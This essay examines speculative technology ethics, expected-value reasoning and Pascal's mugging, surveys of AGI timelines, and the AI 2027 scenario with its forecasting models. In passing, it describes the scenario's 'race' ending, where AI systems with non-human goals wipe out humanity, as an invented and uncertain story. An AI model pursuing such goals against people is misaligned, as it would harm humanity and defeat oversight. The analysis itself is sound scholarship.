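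Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, responded by stressing opportunity costs. Defenders of early discussion had said that raising an irrelevant concern costs less than being unprepared. Nordmann and the Dutch science-policy scholar Arie Rip replied that this ignores what the same people could have been doing instead. Six years earlier, ethicists had worried that ethics was lagging behind nanotechnology. By 2009 the field had its own journal and more than a hundred papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip thought that most of this work was too futuristic. Few ethicists had looked at remote monitoring of patients, for example, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals. (Critics of AGI talk now make the same charge, that it distracts from present harms.)

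Nordmann and Rip also wanted "reality checks". Enthusiasts for nanomedicine promised large amounts of diagnostic data, and ethicists worried about diagnosing diseases that nobody could treat. But more data are useless for diagnosis until researchers know which measurements indicate a disease, so the ethical problem depended on medical knowledge that did not exist. Nordmann and Rip noted that few incentives or institutions held people to account for what they promised. This observation, probably their most useful, also applies to people who issue warnings, since they too seldom face consequences for being wrong.

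The disagreement about priorities is narrower than it looks. Roache wants ethicists to do whatever is most valuable, and any sensible account of value includes what is lost by neglecting other work, so she can accept the argument from opportunity costs. Nordmann and Rip can accept that a remote danger might be important enough to take priority. The two sides differ over how often that happens, and neither offered numbers.

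The German philosopher Armin Grunwald took a middle position in 2010. *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics* (Rueda, 2023) quotes his remark that much of the enhancement debate "can truly be called pure speculation". But he thought speculative ideas were worth discussing if someone first examined what kind of knowledge they contain, separating what people know now from what they assume. He also wanted to stop calling work on such ideas applied ethics, because people expect applied ethics to help them decide what to do, and a scenario with no known probability cannot support a decision. He proposed the name "explorative philosophy" for work that clarifies concepts and prepares for questions that may arise later.

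Grunwald's proposal would prevent some foreshortening, because the label "explorative philosophy" warns readers that a work is speculative. It is less helpful when officials have to decide whether to fund or restrict a line of research before anyone knows which parts of a scenario are realistic. They still have to make that decision even if they are told that the question belongs to philosophy.

Later writers mostly refined the distinction. Rueda separates speculative ethics, which asks "what if?" without trying to predict, from anticipatory ethics, which combines ethical analysis with systematic foresight and suits practical decisions better. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, defends speculation about computing because it can reveal neglected values and questions. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, replies to Nordmann's later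 work, in which Nordmann doubted that responsible innovation needs anticipation at all. Urueña accepts this doubt only for attempts to know what will happen. He thinks people can also examine how plausible and desirable visions of the future are, and he regards Nordmann's warnings as a reason to do so.

### What a small probability is worth

Roache's point about severe outcomes depends on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a future technology might kill all eight billion people alive, and a research programme would reduce the probability of this by a tenth of its current value. Suppose the same money, spent on hospitals, would save 50,000 lives for certain. The hospitals represent the opportunity cost that Nordmann and Rip had in mind.

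| Probability of the catastrophe without the programme | Expected lives the programme saves | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,000,000 | Programme |
| 1 in 1,000 | 800,000 | Programme |
| 1 in 16,000 | 50,000 | Equal |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 800 | Hospitals |

Roache is clearly right that an outcome can be improbable and still deserve preparation. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the catastrophe almost certainly won't happen, but the programme is still expected to save sixteen times as many lives as the hospitals. Below about 1 in 16,000, the hospitals are expected to save more, and nobody can estimate the probability for an unprecedented technology precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that threshold. The assumption that the programme removes a tenth of the risk may be even less certain. If it removed only a thousandth, the probability would have to be above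 1 in 160 for the programme to save more lives than the hospitals.

The larger the possible loss, the lower the probability needed to justify the programme. Someone who counts everyone who might ever live, instead of the eight billion people alive today, can justify it at almost any probability above zero. Critics of expected-value arguments consider this a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

### Pascal's mugging

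Yudkowsky named the problem in 2007, in *Pascal's Mugging*. He was worried about AI design. A person would dismiss an absurd threat with unimaginably large stakes, but an AI that carefully calculated every probability might let such threats control everything it did.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned it into a story about the mathematician Blaise Pascal. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a reward the next day. Pascal refuses, so the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers him extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word. The wallet holds ten livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days, so the expected gain is

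10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. The trick works without infinity because the mugger only has to raise his offer faster than Pascal's confidence falls, and raising the offer takes no effort.

One reply is that confidence should fall as fast as the stakes grow. Hanson suggested what is now called a leverage penalty. If someone claims that your choice will decide the fate of *N* people, the claim should start with a probability of around 1/*N*, since very few people can be in such a position. Multiplying the stakes by the probability then cancels *N*, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could also count against claims that are probable enough to act on. If an astronomer finds an asteroid heading for Earth, billions of lives depend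 on her report, but under the penalty she would have to start by assuming that they almost certainly don't. Good measurements could overcome even that much doubt, but few arguments about future technology are supported by measurements that good.

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* proposes a more general rule, that the probability of any event multiplied by its utility must never exceed some fixed limit. It also points out that if the mugger's words make his story slightly more credible, they do the same for other stories, such as one in which he is an evil tempter and paying him leads to disaster. This second argument is better, because the rule blocks the mugging only by forbidding the unwanted result, and a person who wasn't already trying to avoid muggings would have little reason to adopt the rule.

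Another option is to ignore sufficiently small probabilities, as people do every day. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to justify this on principle, but acknowledges that the cut-off remains a little arbitrary. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues Bostrom's story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. This advice is sensible because a calculation that favours giving your wallet to a stranger in an alley is far more likely to be mistaken than correct.

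Each of these replies has a drawback, and Beckstead and Thomas (2020) prove something close to this in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. They imagine that God gives you, on your deathbed, a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then that one for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the probability by only a tenth of a percent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years that works with probability 0.999⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10²¹, so you almost certainly die without gaining any time.

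To avoid this, you have to refuse at least one trade, turning down an enormously better reward because of a tiny extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that do this timid, and theories that accept every trade reckless. The only alternative is to deny that if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then *A* is better than *C*. Capping the value of happy years makes a theory timid, and so does extreme risk aversion. They find timidity implausible for many kinds of good, including saving lives, because it implies that beyond some point, saving vastly more people hardly matters.

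The label "Pascal's mugging" often doesn't fit speculation about superintelligence, though people who reject such speculation sometimes use it. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticizes the way people now apply the label to any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. Insuring a house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire combines the two, but it isn't a Pascal's mugging, because fires happen and insurers have counted them. The mugger's offer has two faults: its probability is tiny, and only his word supports it. Chalmers gave human-level AI a better than even chance by 2100, and few people who take superintelligence seriously think its probability is anywhere near one in a quadrillion. They still have to show what supports their estimates. A made-up 10 percent risk would escape every objection to tiny probabilities, and in the table above it would beat the hospitals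 by a factor of 1,600.

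## The record of dated predictions about AI

A probability for superintelligence is usually somebody's judgement, and the obvious way to check it is to look at how earlier forecasts turned out. People have published many dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Good, for example, thought it "more probable than not" by 2000, and Vinge gave a range of 2005 to 2030.

This record is biased, though, because as long as AGI does not exist, a predicted date can turn out to be too early but not too late. Someone who said in 1970 that machines would match people by 1990 was wrong by 1991. If he had said 2200 and AGI arrives in 2035, nobody will know he was wrong until then. Every date that has failed so far was therefore too early, and this would be true even if most forecasters were too cautious. The failures alone cannot show that people who predict AGI are too optimistic.

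A single missed date is also weak evidence about the person who gave it. Suppose that in 1965 an optimist gave AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2000 and a sceptic gave it 10 percent. AGI did not arrive by then, which the optimist had thought 40 percent likely and the sceptic 90 percent. This favours the sceptic by only 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or a little over two to one, so it takes many forecasts to tell good forecasters from bad ones.

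### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala made the best-known attempt to study many forecasts together. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute, a Californian group concerned with the risks of AI, had compiled by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Some of the dates were only a range or a vague phrase, so turning each into a single year took some interpretation.

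Armstrong and Sotala sorted the predictors into experts and non-experts, and concluded that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). They also found that forecasters tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. A date that close interests readers, but few will remember the prediction when the date arrives.

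In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, reported that the finding about experts came from a mistake in building and reading the spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. In her group's corrected data, people working specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, probably in part because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it. Sarma and colleagues repeated the original finding in 2026 without mentioning the correction.

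Even without the mistake, the finding would have shown less than people took from it. Experts and laypeople might name similar dates because the experts know nothing special, or because the laypeople got their dates from the experts.

### What the surveys found

People who expect AGI in 150 years seldom write articles about it, so published predictions underrepresent them. A survey reduces this problem by asking everyone in a defined group. Grace's group, AI Impacts, has run four such surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the third, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The dates below are the years by which the combined answers give a 50 percent chance that the predicted event will have happened.

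| Survey taken | Machines better than people at every task | All occupations automatable | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The newest round of the AI Impacts survey did not appear until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses.

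Across successive surveys, the forecast time until machines are better than humans at every task fell from 45 years to 38, then 24, then 18. It fell by 27 years over eight years, so these researchers were not just putting AGI the same number of years away each time. The forecast date for automating all occupations got later between 2016 and 2022, then got earlier.

The dates are less exact than they look. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that an analyst then has to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. If a researcher gives a 10 percent chance within 10 years and 30 percent within 40, her year for 50 percent has to come from the curve. A curve with a constant chance per year reaches 50 percent after 66 years if it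 is fitted to her 10-year answer, and after 78 years if it is fitted to her 40-year answer. That choice moves her date by 12 years, almost as much as the whole shift between 2022 and 2023.

According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its surveys probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. A survey with more company staff might therefore give earlier dates. It is hard to say whether those dates would be more accurate, because company researchers see unreleased models but also have careers, and often shares, that depend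 on rapid progress.

### Why the two questions differ by 69 years

The two questions in the table are nearly the same. Machines pass the every-task test when, unaided, they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Labour is fully automatable when machines can meet that standard in every occupation. Different researchers answered the two questions in 2023, but AI Impacts assigned researchers to the questions at random, and the groups were large, so chance differences between them don't explain the 69-year gap.

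Sarma and colleagues' explanation for the gap, that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, does not fit the questionnaire, which instructed respondents in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption. Sarma and colleagues also at one point describe the every-task question in words from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, about machines that can do *most* professions as well as a typical person. That standard is far lower and would make the gap hardly surprising. They disclose that language models wrote most of their draft and that the drafts sometimes conflated distinct concepts, so their checking may have missed this case.

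The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers had to give dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. A date for "every" task or job is the date for the last one to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate is likely to give a late date, while someone who reads "every task" may just picture a very clever machine. The every-task question also asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may have made their dates a little earlier. AI Impacts still regards the reason for the gap as unclear.

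If a few preceding questions can shift the typical answer by half a century, most of these researchers probably had no settled view about the date. Asking similar people identically worded questions in different years can still show which way opinion is moving, and that movement is easier to trust than the dates they give.

### The newest panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists and industry leaders. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events months ahead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the early results, found that about half the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of what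 the heads of AI companies were warning about.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest AGI forecasts, from April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

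A headline that says experts expect AGI by 2050 leaves out that "if" and makes the date about seven years too early. If AGI has an 80 percent chance of happening at all, and a 50 percent chance of happening by 2050 given that it does, the overall chance by 2050 is 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 percent. The experts put the conditional chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the medians of many people as the views of one.

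Other researchers think AGI has already arrived. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 people who had published on AI. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech, 22.3 percent said AGI already exists and another 43.7 percent expected it within five years. The poll defined AGI more loosely, as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and the sample was small. Although 66 percent thought AGI existed or would within five years, 52.4 percent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent must have believed both. Those beliefs are consistent for someone who expects a breakthrough soon, but it isn't clear what evidence would support that expectation.

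### Forecasts that have come due

No one can score these dates yet, but events can soon show whether forecasts about the next year or two were too early or too late. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 forecasters, recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Half expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in Grace's surveys did. The research organisation Epoch AI compared the forecasters' median answers with what happened.

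| Question | At the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
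| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are good forecasts for a year of such rapid change. They were nearly exact for AI research and mathematics, too high for software and too low for hacking. The large misses were outside the benchmarks. Revenue was almost twice what the forecasters expected, and the public worried much less than they predicted. They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk to "high", and it did. Many had argued that a model would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, but they underestimated the chance that one could help a beginner make a known kind of weapon, which the rating also covered.

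Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. It was $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI number from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of that year at around $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

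A year later, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, that AI experts underestimated it by less, and that company leaders slightly overestimated it. He includes his own mistaken forecast from August 2025, that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

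Todd thinks he went wrong partly by hedging between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, and partly by misjudging how test scores rise. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which steady progress multiplies the odds of solving a problem, *p*/(1 − *p*), by the same factor each year. On FrontierMath the odds rose from 2:98 to about 41:59 during 2025, a factor of 34. Another factor of 34 would give 96 percent by the end of 2026, which is close to what happened. But OpenAI had announced a score of 24 percent for its o3 model in December 2024. If that is the starting score, the factor for 2025 is only 2.2, and the same method gives 60 percent for the end of 2026. The curve is a helpful correction to thinking in percentage points, but with so few measurements the forecast depends heavily on which score is used as the starting point.

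### Early and late

Todd's title is a little too sweeping. The AI Digest group forecast a FrontierMath score of 40 percent for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. Months after the group made that forecast, Todd predicted 32 percent for the end of 2026. But the group expected too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. Todd may have overestimated revenue, since he predicted $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026. He agrees that AI has had no large effects on output or employment across the economy, as he and most other forecasters expected.

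Another scorer found the opposite error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had settled five public predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses, all with deadlines that were too early. The misses include a prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one hit was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be loud because their deadlines are close, so its five cases are some evidence about famous people who make bold statements but not much about forecasters in general.

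The biggest recent error in predicting AI progress too late was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of these. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent and a quarter no more than 30. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon do this kind of mathematics, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of achieving this by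 the end of 2027.

A single event can't refute a 7 percent forecast, since things with a 7 percent chance do happen. But several groups erred in the same direction on the same subject, which is harder to explain by luck. Todd says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Many people presumably shared that assumption, which turned out to be wrong for mathematics.

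Whether predictions about AI were too early or too late depends on the period and the subject. Twentieth-century dates for human-level AI were too early, and so were several well-known promises with deadlines between 2021 and 2025. Forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 about test scores, mathematics and revenue were mostly too late. Some forecasters have erred in both directions within a short time. The lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario moved his date from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then moved their forecast for an AI that can replace human AI researchers back to 2027.

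### From next year's tests to AGI

In April 2026 the panel's experts expected that by the end of the year AI could do software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The same experts put AGI at 2050. That date may also be too late, though being too slow about 2026 does not prove it, and it is reasonable to ask whether the experts have allowed for how often progress has surprised them.

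However, people can have late dates for AGI without expecting slow progress on tests. Ege Erdil, for example, expects AGI to take decades because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. Fast progress on FrontierMath does not contradict his view. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected machines to be better than humans at every task by 2030 did about as well on the short-range questions as those who expected this later. The people with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. A good score for 2025 therefore could not help anyone choose between the two groups' views on AGI.

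Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that a forecaster may be well calibrated on short-term, clearly worded questions and badly calibrated on a distant, vague one. AI researchers have little practice at forecasting and superforecasters lack expertise in AI, and nobody has data on whether practice or expertise matters more. They cite a tournament in which the two groups spent months discussing the risks of AI and still disagreed substantially at the end. The evidence for forecasting skill also covers short periods compared with the more than 8,000 days until 2050. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

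Sarma and colleagues rate the available signals by robustness, meaning how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts AGI. They give the highest rating to growth in computing power, the amount companies are investing, and the shift in forecasts toward earlier dates. Scaling laws get a medium rating because the pattern could break with new designs or training methods. Specific dates for AGI and forecasts of its economic effects get the lowest rating.

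The high rating for investment seems generous. Sarma and colleagues themselves point out that the companies that spend the most often make the boldest forecasts, and that a company may spend heavily only because it fears falling behind a rival. A bold forecast can also attract the money that helps it come true.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although its definition of AGI is easier to meet than most. A good forecast should not drift predictably in one direction, because forecasters who expect their dates to keep getting earlier should move them now. If anything, each year that passes without AGI should push the date later. A long run of earlier dates therefore suggests that forecasters have been reacting too slowly and that the current dates may still be too late. The evidence for this is thin. Grace's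 every-task date moved earlier three times in a row, which would happen one time in eight if earlier and later moves were equally likely. Metaculus users were also reacting to many of the same new models, so their forecasts are not fully independent evidence.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. They suggest two: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI systems doing more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to doubt the later predicted dates. The share of research done by AI is more informative about an intelligence explosion, but AI companies hold most of the data needed to measure it.

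## The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed account of how AI could get from unreliable assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The detail makes it much easier to check than most dated predictions about AI, which give a year and, at best, a probability. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, AI systems that do not share human goals wipe out humanity around 2030, while the "slowdown" ending is more hopeful. The writers said they were aiming for accuracy and not recommending either course. They also called the task impossible, and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go if it broke out in 2027.

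### How the authors wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. His main credential is "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he correctly predicted that models would work through problems in written steps, that developers would get better answers by using more computing power on each one, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's drafts of the new scenario in readable prose, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but he also listed exceptions. The export controls came in late 2022 rather than in mid-2024, as Kokotajlo had predicted. AI beat people at the negotiation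 game Diplomacy three years sooner than he expected, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen.

This is a remarkable result for 2021. But it is only one essay, which people noticed because it turned out well, and nobody has counted the similar essays that turned out badly. It also stopped at 2026, and *AI 2027* is the sequel Kokotajlo had promised about the following years. His success therefore covers a period when human researchers did most of the work of improving AI, and is weaker evidence about a period when AI does it.

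The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with events up to mid-2025 and then working out what would happen next. When they reached the end, they discarded the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of war game, and collected comments from more than a hundred people. They added the hopeful ending after writing the first, in which things go badly.

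When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's own median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, and that the team kept the earlier year partly because "it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that they thought progress had about an 80% chance of being slower. A note explaining that 2027 was not the median appeared on the scenario's page only in November 2025.

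Writing a story one period at a time also tends to make it too fast. Suppose AI has to pass through four stages. Each will most likely take six months, but the average is a year, because a stage can run years longer than six months but at most six months shorter. A writer who always chooses the most likely length will finish the story in two years. Under one standard distribution with this shape (a gamma distribution), the most likely total is three and a half years. The team built two models of the whole process, which can correct for this.

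### From coding agents to superintelligence

The story opens with AI agents that can order a burrito but often make mistakes, while specialised coding agents are starting to save programmers hours or days. In late 2025 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, prepares to train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about 200 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. The company focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. In 2027 its models take over that research, China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety as they compete for the lead.

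The decisive event is the arrival of a superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. The team estimated when it would arrive in two ways. The first extended the trend in METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The second estimated when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench's research problems, then added time for each remaining gap between those problems and real work.

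A separate model covered what would happen next. The table shows its median estimates, from AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, alongside the dates in the story.

| Milestone | Speed of AI research, relative to humans alone | Model's median and range | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | not listed here | starting point | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
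| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human | 250 times | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next by improving software alone, and then allowed for how much AI would speed them up. They thought people would need 19 years to get from the superhuman researcher to the superintelligent one. If the speed-up rises smoothly from *m*₀ to *m*₁ along the way, by the same percentage for each human-year of progress, then *T* years of human work take

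*t* = *T* × (1/*m*₀ − 1/*m*₁) ÷ ln(*m*₁/*m*₀).

With *T* = 19, *m*₀ = 25 and *m*₁ = 250, this comes to about three and a half months, close to the interval in the table. The final step, to superintelligence, would take people 95 years, but by the same formula it takes about two months.

The 95-year figure is a guess, with an 80 percent interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. In the formula, the lower end gives a day and a half and the upper end gives about 1,700 years. The story's date of December 2027 is one possibility within that range, but readers can't tell from the prose how wide the range is.

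The story therefore mixes extrapolation, judgement and invention. Its figures for computing power, benchmark scores and company revenue in 2025 and 2026 mostly extrapolate existing trends. The dates for later milestones roughly agree with the models, whose most important inputs are judgements like the 95 years. But the models did not generate the story, since the team had nearly finished writing it when METR published its time-horizon trend in March 2025. The team invented the company, the theft and the political manoeuvres, though it chose them because they seemed likely. It also invented the goal that the AI ends up with. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland recalled giving that goal a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and said that any specific guess about an AI's goals would be unlikely to be right.

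### The dispute over the growth curve

The most detailed technical criticism came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) went through the roughly 300 lines of code behind the date for a superhuman coder and found problems with both forecasting methods. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely sympathetic response, much of the criticism concerned one curve that the forecasters used for time horizons.

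On an exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. The forecasters also gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. Suppose AI's time horizon is 15 minutes, the first doubling takes five months, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Reaching that horizon requires 13 doublings, which take 65 months on the exponential curve but only 37 on the superexponential one. The superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon after 50 months.

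If AI had started out far worse, with a horizon of 14 seconds, it would need six more doublings. This would delay the superhuman coder by another two and a half years on the exponential curve, but by only six months on the superexponential curve. Adopting the superexponential curve therefore largely determines the forecast, and AI's starting ability has little effect on it.

One argument for such a curve is that later doublings should be easier. Someone who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a twelve-month one without learning much, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require new skills. But this does not show that each doubling should take exactly 10 percent less time than the last, and a small change in that percentage moves the date considerably. With 5 percent, the 13 doublings take 49 months.

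Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before it appeared, and in June 2025 he released a revised model that addressed some of the objections. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, but it still gave a roughly 25 to 40 percent chance of one by the end of 2027. titotal thought most of the objections still applied. The forecasters replied that theirs was the least bad model available and invited critics to build a better one. A third party, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, welcomed the substance of the criticism but thought titotal went too far in several places in demanding that calculations match past data.

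The "least bad" reply is reasonable for someone who has to name a date. It does not justify much confidence in the date, and titotal's main concern was that people were making major life decisions based on it. Later events supported part of the criticism. In early 2026 the forecasters reported that a time-horizon graph they had shared contained an error. Progress had been only 66 percent as fast as on that graph, but 104 percent as fast as in a correct run of their model. By August 2026, they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would.

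The other method had problems too. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had contributed their own estimates to the project, argued in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* that an AI could get a top score on RE-Bench and still be very far from a superhuman coder. RE-Bench problems take about 500 lines of code and eight hours of skilled work in a controlled setting, while the superhuman coder had to handle every coding task in AI research at 30 times the speed of a leading company's best engineer. In *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic added that people who list the gaps between a test and real work usually find more once AI has closed the first ones.

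### How 2025 compared with the story

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 100 percent meant that progress had kept up with the scenario and 50 percent meant that it had gone half as fast. Averaged by category, the results came to between 58 and 66 percent, and the team settled on roughly 65 percent. Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75 percent, but the team chose the lower figure because seven of the predictions concerned computing power and it did not want that subject to count for so much.

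| Prediction | Story | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

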